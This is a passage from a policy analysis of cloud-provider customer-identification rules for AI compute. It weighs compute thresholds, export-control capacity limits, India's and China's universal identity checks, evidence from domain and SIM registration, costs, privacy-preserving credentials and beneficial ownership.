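The emergency powers behind the 2024 federal proposal apply only to transactions that involve a foreign interest. They cover a front company renting for a foreign buyer, if someone can establish the buyer's interest, but not a wholly American developer or criminal. The need to tell foreign customers from American ones might justify asking Americans who they are, but only until the provider has confirmed that a customer is American.

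President Biden's 2023 order on AI stayed within this limit. It used emergency powers for foreign cloud customers. For American companies, it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry, to call for reports from those developing the largest models and those that possessed very large clusters. It did not ask the clusters' owners to identify their American customers. A lasting duty to identify Americans would almost certainly need a statute.

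The precedent is the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks identify Americans and foreigners alike. The Supreme Court upheld its record-keeping rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, does not protect a customer's interest in the bank's own records. The letter in Issues in Science and Technology uses the same comparison to answer the charge of surveillance: providers would collect and check customer details without showing the government anything that customers store or run. That is a good answer about collecting the details but a weaker one about sharing them, because the letter also calls for providers to report who their customers are to federal authorities. Banks mostly keep identity records themselves, and report large cash transactions and suspicious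 activity.

Courts would probably scrutinize an identification duty more closely if it covered small accounts. People use rented servers to publish anonymously, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court protected the right to hand out anonymous political leaflets. A duty limited to very large rentals hardly affects anonymous speech, since the customers are companies. SB 1047 reduced the concern further by allowing operators to ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of information identifying a particular person.

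The more serious legal problem with SB 1047 was its requirement to hand records to the attorney general on request. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The court left the requirement to keep a register in place. The federal Stored Communications Act also generally forbids companies that sell storage or processing to the public to give customer records to a government without legal process, though a subpoena is enough for names, payment details and connection times. A state could therefore revive almost all of section 22604 if it required a subpoena instead of a request.

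## Every customer above a compute threshold

Under a compute threshold, a provider must identify any customer whose rental is large enough, so it doesn't have to tell Americans from foreigners. California's SB 1047 would have worked this way for a few very large customers. Egan and Heim's 2023 plan is still the most developed one for a general duty of this kind, and later proposals borrow a good deal from it.

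### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim define their threshold in total operations, because more computation generally produces a more capable model and providers can work out the total from their billing records. Only providers with enough chips to host a run of that size would have any obligations. Egan and Heim expected these to be companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia, which can afford the compliance work.

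They argued that the scheme would affect very few customers because few would be near the threshold. AI projects differ in size by orders of magnitude, so most customers would either pass the threshold from the start or never approach it. They gave no usage data for this expectation, but prices make it plausible for a high threshold. On the chips in the earlier examples, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. If 100 customers a year spent that much, checking them all would cost $3,900 at the $39 a check that the Commerce Department assumed in 2024, or $450,000 at $4,500 a check, the top of the range that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted for banks. Both are far below the $39 million in the earlier example of one provider verifying a million accounts.

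Most customers of this size negotiate a contract that states their total compute in advance, so the provider can check their identity before they start. For the others, Egan and Heim want the provider to keep a running count of compute used, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider should finish the check before the customer reaches the threshold, or cut the customer off at that point. The company with 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The warnings would come on days 72 and 116, leaving the provider 29 days after the second warning to finish the check.

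### What later proposals kept and changed

The same two researchers soon endorsed a higher threshold, the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's order, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the threshold rose roughly fivefold, from a level that a handful of models had reached to one that none had. They favored it because it left out existing models and would cover the next generation. Egan and Heim had also reported that training compute was doubling every six to twelve months. If that continued, the largest runs have grown between 8 and 64 times in three years, and the leading developers are now well past 10²⁶.

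The December comment also proposed a measure to cover rentals below the threshold. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much compute they had contracted to each region of the world, without naming customers. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might mean that developers there were splitting their work to stay under the threshold, or sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. These totals would be easy to produce, but they depend on customers' stated locations, which a careful evader would falsify.

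In 2024 Heim and colleagues kept a high threshold for domestic customers and asked providers to do more than measure how much compute customers use. They think providers can probably tell from technical records, such as which chips a customer uses and how, whether a job is training a model or running a finished one. But they list reliable detection of deliberately disguised jobs as an unsolved problem. They left out customers who only use ready-made models through a provider's service, because those customers never control the hardware.

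All of these schemes rely on the provider's own count, and a provider may not want to lose a customer worth $100 million. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies allocate to customers. It rates such audits as medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive, and notes that nobody yet uses them to verify compliance with export controls.

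### Four things a provider could count

A provider could measure a customer's size by the chips it holds at one time, the chip-hours it uses, the operations those chips perform, or the money it pays. Which customers count as large depends on the measure. The table uses chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, have a TPP of 15,800, run at 40% utilisation and cost $2 an hour.

| Customer | Capacity at one time (TPP) | Chip-hours | Operations | Cost |
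|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip for ten hours | 15,800 | 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | $20 |
| 20,000 chips for one day | 316 million | 480,000 | 6.9 × 10²³ | $960,000 |
| 760 chips for 90 days | 12 million | 1.6 million | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $3.3 million |
| 700 chips for two years | 11 million | 12 million | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | $25 million |
| 32,000 chips for 90 days | 506 million | 69 million | 10²⁶ | $138 million |

A capacity threshold is the simplest to apply, because the provider knows a customer's capacity as soon as it assigns the chips. However, it misses customers who do a lot of computing by running fewer chips for longer. The company with 700 chips does 25 times as much computing as the company with 20,000 chips, with only 3.5% of the capacity.

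Counting total operations catches the patient customer only if the count runs long enough. The 700 chips perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a count that restarts every January would miss half of this customer's total. But a count that never restarts would eventually catch companies that train nothing. A company running a customer-service chatbot on 2,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about four years.

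The rule also has to say how to count operations. A provider that knows the chip-hours but not the utilisation might assume that the chips ran at full speed, and its count would then reach 10²⁶ after 28 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. Egan and Heim note that experiments and revisions can bring a developer's total compute use to between two and four times that of the training run. A company whose finished model took 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train could therefore reach 10²⁶ by the provider's count.

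Chip-hours are the easiest total to audit because they appear on the invoice, but newer chips do more computing per hour. Customers using chips that are twice as fast can do twice the computing before they reach the threshold, so the measure misses customers with the best hardware.

Customer spending is the only figure that every provider already has. But a threshold in dollars favours customers who get large discounts or pay with promotional credits, and it can include a film studio that spends millions on storage. The amount of compute it corresponds to also changes with chip prices, as it would have under SB 1047's cost condition.

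Total operations are probably the best measure for finding developers of very large models, because they correspond most closely to what the developer has made. Capacity is a better measure for a duty that must apply from the first day.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The chip rule of November 2026 sets a capacity limit of 12,000,000 TPP on the compute that a data centre supplies to companies from certain countries, including China.

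TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* implies the same figure by equating 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The newer H200 has the same peak speed and more memory, and BIS (2026) names it in a January rule as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. The limit therefore comes to about 760 chips:

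12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40% utilisation, 760 of these chips perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years:

10²⁶ ÷ (760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10.4 years

Nobody would train a model that slowly. Finishing in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, or 42 times the limit. So a customer can exceed the November limit and still be far below the threshold that Heim and Egan supported. The smallest cluster that SB 1047 would have covered is about 130 times the limit.

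The low figure makes more sense for an export control. In a year, 760 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations, the size SB 1047's author gave for the largest models in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wants to limit the compute that companies in these countries use to run advanced models, and running a model can take far fewer chips than training it.

A single rented chip has a 760th of the capacity limit. Working alone at the same rate, it would need about 7,900 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a customer who rents it for ten hours performs about one seven-millionth of that total. This customer falls below both limits, but comes much closer to the capacity limit because capacity doesn't depend on how long the rental lasts.

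The bureau applies the 12,000,000 limit to covered companies' combined compute. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Twenty covered companies with 40 chips each would together hold 800 chips and take a data centre over the limit, while one covered company with 700 chips at an unlinked site would not exceed it. How the compute is added up is in some doubt, because Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes compute supplied to "an entity", which might mean one company at a time. Morrison Foerster calls the method of aggregation a key issue for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

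If the limit does apply to customers' combined compute, the threshold mostly helps small data centres. An operator with 500 of these chips at one unlinked site cannot exceed the limit, whoever its customers are. An operator with 10,000 chips has to know where even its 40-chip customers are headquartered, since any of them could push the total over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether the bureau would count them together, and whether to keep the covered customers' compute separate.

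The January 2025 rule, which the bureau never enforced and has now formally rescinded, used the same unit, TPP, to set export quotas for whole countries. A threshold for identifying customers has to apply to each customer's total compute, because a country's total doesn't show whom to identify.

### A total known only afterwards

A provider that counts operations learns that a customer has passed the threshold only once it has happened. Egan and Heim accept this but argue that, in practice, providers can identify large customers early, because these customers have to reserve thousands of scarce chips in advance and purchases in the tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. Their argument holds as long as chips stay scarce and large rentals require negotiation. It is weaker for a customer who adds chips gradually through an ordinary account.

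The warnings deal with gradual growth only if they come early enough. A customer using 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, and the 80% warning would leave less than six days to find the owners of a company that might be hiding them. Cutting the customer off at the threshold achieves little, because developers save copies of a model throughout training, and the customer can keep a copy that has had nearly all the training the threshold was meant to flag.

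The provider should therefore complete the identity check by the first warning. This adds few checks if Egan and Heim are right that few customers fall between the warning and the threshold. A customer at 10% of the threshold has already spent about $14 million, so a check at that point would still exempt almost all customers.

### Use divided among accounts or providers

Some bank customers split their deposits to stay under a reporting threshold, and Egan and Heim expect some cloud customers to split large projects in the same way. They want providers to detect when one customer is posing as several. They think providers probably do some of this already, to stop people from evading their terms of service.

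Splitting a large training run also slows it down, because training works best on one cluster with fast links, and chips scattered among unconnected data centres exchange data much more slowly. The threshold is therefore harder to evade with a single enormous training run than with many separate jobs, such as experiments, preparing data or running finished models, which divide easily. The bureau decided to count linked data centres together, which suggests that it doesn't regard separate buildings as much of an obstacle, though two rival clouds that merely share a customer would hardly count as linked.

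Cloud providers cannot see what their customers rent from competitors. Heim and Egan would require providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold, and they suggest using a cryptographic technique called private set intersection. Two providers would encode their lists of near-threshold customers and compare the encoded lists. Each would learn only which of its own customers also appear on the other's list.

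Antitrust law is one obstacle, because regulators worry when competitors exchange information about their customers. Egan and Heim take some hope from a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But lists of large customers are more valuable to a competitor than descriptions of malware, so the precedent is not close. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance, or protection in a statute if necessary. They also suggest that companies could report only to the government, which would add up the totals. This would reduce the antitrust problem, but it would give officials a list of large American customers, which emergency powers would probably not authorize.

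The harder problem is that matching customers across providers needs reliable names. Customers below the threshold have not had to prove who they are, so providers will not match someone who gives each of them a different company name. Providers could compare payment details, or start checking identity well below the threshold, which works better but brings more customers into the scheme. That trade-off is mild at 10²⁶ operations, because a customer would need ten providers to keep each share at 10%, and each share would still cost $14 million. It would be much worse with a threshold of a few hundred chips, since many ordinary companies rent dozens.

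Egan and Heim's scheme also leaves a gap by placing no duty on providers too small to host a threshold run. These providers would have no reason to count their customers' compute use, let alone share the count. Covering them would mean basing the duty on what their customers might be doing with other providers, which they cannot know.

### Harm that needs little compute

Attackers who rent a few servers to send phishing emails or control stolen computers may not use AI chips. Heim and Egan leave out cloud use that doesn't involve advanced AI chips, which they say is probably most cloud use. A compute threshold therefore does nothing about the kind of abuse that prompted the 2024 federal proposal.

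A compute threshold also misses some dangerous uses of AI. A customer can run or adapt a model that someone else has trained, using a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. Egan and Heim accepted that the threshold would miss small specialised models too, because they thought covering every model would burden industry heavily and collect too much information to be useful. They would leave such risks to other safeguards, including cooperation between government and industry on cyberattacks and intelligence work on known actors.

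This is a fair reply if the purpose of identifying customers is to find the developers of the largest models, but not if it is to prevent crime. Egan and Heim recognized this limit and suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 executive order, so that all customers would get a light check and those above the threshold would get the full one.

### Falling cost per operation

Chips get faster and cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more customers every year. Suppose the price of an operation halves every two years. A run that costs $139 million today would cost $35 million in four years and under $9 million in eight, when many mid-sized companies could afford it. A capacity limit also covers more customers over time, because it takes fewer chips to reach it. The November limit is equivalent to 760 chips at 15,800 TPP each, but it would be 380 if chips were twice as powerful.

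Egan and Heim propose that government and industry review the threshold regularly, but their reasons for changing it conflict. Better training methods reduce the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but society may also become better at handling what such models can do, which is a reason to raise it.

Where to set the threshold depends on its purpose. If officials want to know which companies are building the most advanced models, they can raise it as those models grow, and the number of customers it covers will stay small. If they want to identify anyone who can build a model of a given level of danger, they have to lower it as methods improve, while falling prices bring more customers above it each year. The rule would then cover a handful of companies at first and gradually come close to covering everyone who rents AI chips.

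## Everyone, including individual developers and small accounts

A provider that has to identify every customer doesn't need to determine who is foreign or track how much compute anyone uses. India and China already require this of companies that rent out servers. American proposals have not gone that far, although Egan and Heim wanted a light check on customers below their threshold.

### What a universal duty solves

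Checking everyone may add less paperwork than it seems to, because a foreign-only rule may lead providers to collect details from most Americans anyway. It also closes the two easiest ways around a narrower rule, which are claiming to be American and splitting a large customer's work among small accounts. An attacker or large customer would instead need a false identity that passes the check, which costs money and may leave a trail.

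Requiring every customer to prove who they are also covers the ordinary cybercrime that a threshold misses, since a phishing page can run on a server that rents for about $5 a month.

Fairness is another argument for checking everyone. A student in Nairobi and a student in Nebraska would fill in the same form, whereas a foreign-only rule treats only the first as a possible threat. But the form is much easier for someone with a passport, a bank account and a fixed address, so the burden would still be somewhat unequal.

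Governments want cloud customers' names for two reasons. Some attackers will give up or go elsewhere if they have to identify themselves, and after an attack, investigators can use the names to find out who rented the server. A rule that fails to deter attackers can still help investigators trace them, and most of the available evidence concerns deterrence.

### India's rule

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's agency for cyber incidents, mainly wanted to trace attackers. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) give as their reason that investigators sometimes could not get the information they needed from providers. The directions cover data centres, cloud companies, VPN services and firms that rent out virtual private servers, which are slices of a machine that behave like separate computers.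 For every customer, the provider must record:

- a validated name, address and contact number
- the dates of the rental and the IP addresses the customer used
- the email address, IP address and time of sign-up
- the purpose of the rental
- the "ownership pattern" of the customer

The provider must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. There is no exemption for small accounts or for any nationality. The directions were due to take effect 60 days after 28 April 2022. Companies asked for more time to set up the checks, and CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave them until 25 September to start validating names, addresses and phone numbers.

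The directions do not specify how a cloud company should validate a name. An annex lists acceptable documents, including passports, voter cards and the national Aadhaar number, but the text refers to it only in the paragraph on cryptocurrency firms. Providers have therefore built different checks. AWS's *Manage accounts in India* describes Amazon's process. A customer supplies a document such as a tax card, voter card or driving licence, and the name on it must exactly match the name on the account. Amazon also charges the customer's card two rupees, which it refunds, and sends a code to the customer's phone. Customers cannot use the services until they pass these checks.

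*Customer validation*, from the Indian cloud company E2E Networks, requires Indian customers to prove their identity with Aadhaar through DigiLocker, the government's document service, before they can create anything. NeevCloud's *Customer Validation Process for Indian Customers* requires only one verified contact per account, which may leave other people using the account unidentified.

Amazon's instructions apply this check to customers whose contact or billing address is in India, so they don't cover someone who gives an address in Dubai. India wrote the rule for everyone, but at a global provider its reach depends partly on the address a customer gives, and a false address is easy to supply.

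VPN companies reacted most sharply. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) pointed out that many of these services exist to keep their users anonymous. ExpressVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India that year but kept offering Indian IP addresses from servers abroad.

### China's rule

China's requirement is broader, and the country supports it with other controls. Article 21 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) requires companies to obtain customers' real identity information before providing internet access, proxy services, domain names, server hosting or cloud services, and to refuse service to customers who won't provide it. Microsoft says business customers of Azure in China must show a state-registered business licence.

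The same law tries to deal with people who pass an identity check and then hand the account to someone else. It limits how many phone cards and bank accounts one person may open. Internet companies must recheck account holders' identities when monitoring detects signs of fraud, and may restrict or suspend the service. Hosting companies must also take reasonable care to spot customers who use their servers to support fraud. Because the identity check at sign-up is only one part of this system, its separate effect would be hard to measure even with good data.

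Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after measurement of attacks from rented servers in either country. The closest evidence comes from domain names and SIM cards, which criminals also buy cheaply and throw away.

### What happened when registries checked domain buyers

Domain names are a good comparison because criminals often buy them along with servers, online and within minutes. In December 2009 the registry for China's .cn names began to require paper documents. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the spam domains in three spam feeds and a blocklist from November 2009 to March 2010, and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 of them. Spammers stopped registering .cn names almost at once. By mid-January they were registering as many Russian .ru names as they had .cn names, and the total amount of spam did not change.

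The minimum price of a .cn name also rose, from one yuan to 69, so the study cannot separate the effect of the document requirement from that of the price. Together, the two changes did not reduce spam overall.

Denmark had a better result. In November 2017 the .dk registry tightened its identity checks and closed the domains of people who did not prove who they were. By the end of March 2018, suspected scam shops had fallen from 3,075 (6.73% of active .dk web shops) to 475 (1.03%), according to DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk names. DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that about 50 remained after further tightening for foreign customers. DIFO commissioned the counts, and there was no comparison group. The counts cover only .dk, so the shops may have reopened under other endings, as the spammers did.

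The largest study, *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), examined 14,474 domains that phishers had registered through 31 companies and looked for features associated with more or less abuse. Registration restrictions were associated with 63% less abuse, but these included reserving names for a region or profession as well as checking identity, and the link is a correlation. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious domains. Letting customers use software to create accounts or register names automatically was associated with 401% more.

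Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registry checked identities, criminals would turn to stolen identities or break into legitimate websites. Their 63% figure applies when criminals can go elsewhere, so a universal rule would probably achieve less per provider.

Driving attackers to hosts abroad may still be worth something, because they can then no longer pass for American visitors. That would be a partial success for the US government even if the number of attacks stayed the same, but it would make little difference to victims of a phishing gang.

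### What SIM registration achieved

Many governments make buyers of prepaid SIM cards show identification, for much the same reasons. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, reported in both *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) and *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) that there was no evidence that mandatory registration reduces crime. Operators have to carry out the registration, so the GSMA has an interest in the answer. A shortage of studies also doesn't show that registration has no effect. *Missed connections*, a law review article, also describes the evidence as largely anecdotal, and adds that the United States, Britain and Israel manage without such a rule.

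Official counts from the Philippines don't settle whether SIM registration reduces crime. The country's registration law took effect in December 2022, and the deadline for existing cards passed in July 2023. Manila Bulletin's *Scam complaints declined, then surged after SIM registration* (2023) reports the telecoms regulator's testimony that complaints about text scams fell while people were registering and rose sharply after the deadline. The police, however, credited registration with a 42.9% fall in cybercrime, according to Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works*.

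A year later, a lawmaker defending the regulator's budget told Congress that daily complaints had dropped from 121,826 in December 2022 to 193. But the Daily Tribune (2024) reported that he also gave a total of only 51,874 complaints from September 2022 to 26 December. That is about 443 a day, slightly below the current average of 489 he cited. ABS-CBN's *DICT to work with telcos to improve SIM registration law* then reported 351,699 scam calls in the first quarter of 2025, up from 108,157 a year earlier. None of these figures is compared with another country's, and complaints also rise when people learn where to complain.

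There is better evidence on why SIM registration disappoints. Global Voices' *Why do Bart Simpson and Monkey D. Luffy have registered SIM cards* (2023) reports that a Philippine anti-crime commission registered SIM cards using fake IDs and pictures of cartoon characters. In Russia, about 43 million SIM cards, or 12.5% of the total, have incorrect identities, according to Biometric Update's *Countries tighten screws on biometric SIM registration*. Criminals can also pay people to register cards for them, which the Daily Tribune (2026) lists along with borrowed IDs and overseas call centres. India requires identification for phone numbers, but WhatsApp banned at least 8 million accounts with Indian numbers every month from August 2024 to January 2026, according to Commsrisk, a telecoms news site.

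There is also little evidence that registration helps trace criminals. Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* mentions three kidnapping investigations in which the register is known to have helped, a small benefit from registering a country of more than 200 million people. A cloud register might do better, because a provider can check a document against a government database, which a street vendor selling SIM cards may not bother to do. But if an attacker bought an account from someone else, the register would still show the seller's name.

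### What checks cost small customers

At the Commerce Department's price of $39, a manual check costs nearly eight months' rent on a $5 server, and almost twice what someone pays for one AI chip for ten hours at $2 an hour. Software is far cheaper. The payments company Stripe launched an automated document check in 2021 at $1.50 each. If a provider with a million accounts used software at that price, and 5% of customers then needed the $39 manual review, the total would be about $3.5 million:

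1,000,000 × $1.50 + 50,000 × $39 = $3.45 million

That is less than a tenth of the cost of checking everyone by hand. A small host with 2,000 customers would pay about $7,000 on the same assumptions, though it would also have to build the system, handle appeals and protect the data. Those costs are no lower for a host with few customers, and they fall hardest on the small firms that individual developers often use. Customers would also spend time on the form, about 167,000 hours for a million people at ten minutes each.

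Some customers will give up rather than prove who they are. The best evidence is *Implications of mandatory registration of mobile phone users in Africa* (Jentzsch, 2012), which followed 32 sub-Saharan countries from 2000 to 2010 and found that mandatory registration slowed the growth of mobile phone use. The study compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed national differences. Its result can't be used to estimate a drop-out rate for cloud customers, since a web developer in Berlin has little in common with a first-time phone buyer in 2008, but even a small rate matters when the requirement applies to everyone.

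Suppose one new customer in 1,000 is an attacker, and an identity check turns away 60% of attackers and 5% of honest customers. Out of a million applicants, the check stops 600 attackers and turns away 49,950 honest customers, or about 83 for each attacker stopped. If one in 100 is an attacker, it turns away only about eight honest customers for each attacker stopped. A cheap host that criminals favour may therefore have good reason to check everyone, even if a large business cloud does not.

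Other people cannot pass an identity check at all. The GSMA estimates that about 1 billion people may have no formal identification, a figure quoted in TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security*. Privacy International's *SIM card registration* says that registration tends to exclude the poorest people and undocumented migrants. Many people without identification will never rent a server, so the GSMA figure overstates the problem for cloud computing. But providers can also exclude people who do have papers. In *Unable to Complete AWS Customer Verification*, a post on Amazon's help forum, an Indian customer says the system would not accept Aadhaar, the only ID the customer had. E2E, by contrast, asks Indian customers for their Aadhaar number.

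Some people have good reason not to give a provider their name. A rented server lets a reporter receive leaked documents, or an exile run a news site, without relying on a large platform. India's directions let CERT-In order a provider to hand over information when the agency is responding to or preventing a cyber incident, in near real time if it wants, and they don't mention a court. The Chinese and Indian rules also cover services that hide a user's IP address, and they more or less have to, because anyone who can rent an anonymous server can set up a private VPN on it. A democracy that required every customer to prove their identity would have more safeguards, but providers would still hold a file linking each of these people to a server.

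Ordinary users may see it differently. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023) found that phone users interviewed in Kenya and Tanzania overwhelmingly supported SIM registration, largely because it made fraudsters easier to find. Six participants worried that it would push people into using SIM cards registered in someone else's name.

Identity records also leak. A hacker offered 1.3 billion Indonesian SIM registration records, including national identity numbers, according to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*. Mexico scrapped its first phone register in 2011 after the database turned up for sale, according to Biometric Update's *Mexico's national biometric register of mobile phone users proposal advances*. Mexico is now building a new register that must cover 160.3 million lines, according to the Mexico Daily Post's *Cell phone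 registration in Mexico* (2026). In 2025 the chat service Discord said attackers had accessed identity photos of about 70,000 users through an outside support company.

The longer a provider must keep identity records, the more people a breach can expose. Under a five-year rule, a provider with a million customers that loses and replaces 200,000 a year will eventually hold records on a million former customers as well as the current million. The harm also depends on what the provider keeps. India requires cloud companies to validate names and addresses but does not tell them to store copies of documents. E2E Networks says it never receives or stores the full Aadhaar number, only enough data to show that the customer passed the identity check. A thief would get much less from that data than from passport scans.

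### Lighter checks

The lightest check uses a payment card and a phone. The provider makes a small charge to the card, which the bank may ask the customer to approve, and sends a code to the phone. This proves that someone controls a working card and number at that moment, and it gives the provider almost no information beyond what it would hold anyway. It doesn't stop an attacker with a stolen card and a rented number, but it makes opening 500 accounts slower and more expensive, which is probably its main benefit. Amazon uses both steps in India alongside the document check. Domain sellers are laxer. Nosyk and colleagues found that 26 of 31 companies sent a confirmation email, but only six checked that a phone number worked.

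A provider can also wait for a sign of trouble before asking for documents. Punktum dk, which now runs Denmark's .dk registry, partly works this way. It verifies Danish customers through the national electronic ID, but assesses foreign customers for risk and asks only the riskier ones for documents. If the registry suspects that an owner's details are wrong, the seller must contact the owner to confirm them, according to Zone Media's *NIS2 requirements for .DK domains*. Since June 2026, anyone who looks up a .dk name can also see whether its holder has passed a check, according to Punktum dk's *We are now displaying the registrant's ID status* (2026). For a cloud company, signs of trouble could include a phishing complaint, a server scanning thousands of strangers' machines, or one card paying for dozens of new accounts.

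Checking identity only after a complaint spares nearly all honest customers, but it often comes too late. An attacker who needs a server for three hours will be gone before the complaint arrives. Nosyk and colleagues found that how quickly companies took down phishing domains had little effect on how many phishers registered, probably because even a short-lived site collects some passwords. Signals that appear at sign-up, such as bulk orders, are therefore more useful than complaints.

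A third approach lets customers prove one fact and keep the rest private. A government issues a digital credential to a person's phone. The government combines each fact in the credential, such as the holder's age or nationality, with a random number and computes a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. It then signs the list of fingerprints. To prove her nationality, the holder reveals only that fact, its random number and the signed list. The provider recomputes the fingerprint, finds it in the list and checks the signature.

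Two providers could still recognise her, because the signed list looks the same each time. A zero-knowledge proof solves this by letting the phone prove that it holds a validly signed list without showing the list. The phone can also compute a separate pseudonym for each provider:

pseudonym = F(secret key, provider's name)

Here F is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. A person always has the same pseudonym at one provider, so the provider can limit how many accounts they open and keep them out if it has banned them. Another provider sees an unrelated pseudonym for that person.

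Parts of this already exist. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and Google released software for zero-knowledge age checks in 2025. No large cloud company seems to accept such a credential in place of a name. India's rule would not allow it, because the provider must hold the customer's validated name and address. The 2024 US proposal would also have required names from foreign customers, though a credential could have let Americans prove they were exempt.

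The credential works as a deterrent, but it doesn't help police trace an offender because it gives them only a pseudonym. A designer can let the issuer reveal the holder under a court order, so that thousands of hosting companies don't have to keep identity documents. That seems fair for a developer in Lyon, but it doesn't protect a dissident whose own government issues the credential. Like every other check, it can also fail when someone lends or sells an account.

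### Whether one rented chip is worth checking

Checking the identity of a customer who rents one chip for ten hours does nothing to stop anyone from training a frontier model, because the rental is millions of times too small.

Running a model is different. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that people can cheaply get much more out of an existing model by letting it compute for longer or connecting it to tools. One technique raised a 4-billion-parameter model to the level of o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. They also cite teams with few resources that have built systems for finding software vulnerabilities.

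That weakens the claim that small rentals are harmless, but it doesn't make an identity check effective. A model of 4 billion parameters runs on a good home computer, so an attacker who wants to avoid the check doesn't need the cloud. The largest open models, with about a trillion parameters, do need rented hardware or an expensive machine. At half a byte per parameter they take up 500 gigabytes, which requires at least seven H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A standard eight-chip machine would cost $16 an hour at the earlier price, so even these users stay far below any proposed threshold. Attackers who use a company's own model don't need chips. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built its 2025 operation around Anthropic's Claude Code, which Anthropic was better placed to notice than any chip rental firm.

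Goemans and colleagues are cautious about identity checks in the cloud and list privacy law among the obstacles. They see more promise in combining signals. A spike in computing use together with signs of dangerous content might justify a closer look, unless the activity fits the known purposes of a verified customer. Identification then mainly helps honest customers with unusual workloads, such as a security firm that scans code for flaws all day, and a provider could let them choose whether to identify themselves.

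Cyber misuse is a reason to care about small accounts, but it doesn't justify singling out AI chips, because a phisher's $5 server has no AI chip. A rule that checked everyone who rented a chip for an hour but ignored ordinary servers would burden students and miss most of the crime it was meant to address.

Requiring identity checks for every server would match the scope of the problem, but the record from domains and SIM cards doesn't show that it would reduce the total amount of crime. For small accounts, the evidence favours checking cards and phone numbers at sign-up, limiting bulk account creation, and requiring documents when something looks wrong, although some first attacks will get through. A government that mainly wants foreign hackers off its own country's servers could still reasonably prefer to check everyone, because that goal is met even if the hackers only move elsewhere.

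## Companies and the people who own them

A provider learns very little about who runs a company by checking that it exists. Anyone can form a Delaware company through an online agent for a state fee of about $100. The certificate of incorporation must give the company's name and the address of a registered agent, a business that accepts legal papers for thousands of companies, but it need not name any shareholders. A provider therefore can't tell from a genuine certificate whether a customer is a Texan's consulting business or the purchasing arm of a foreign laboratory.

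A company's name doesn't show who is behind it. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In November the Malaysian government advised data centres not to serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed of Singapore, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Checking customers against those seven names takes seconds, but it can miss a blacklisted company whose owners have registered another name, which they can do within days.

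Providers therefore need to find the beneficial owner behind the company. In example (b), a Singapore firm legally owns 40% of a Delaware company, and a resident of Shenzhen owns 60% of the Singapore firm. Whether the resident counts as a beneficial owner depends on which test the rule uses.

### Four tests for an owner

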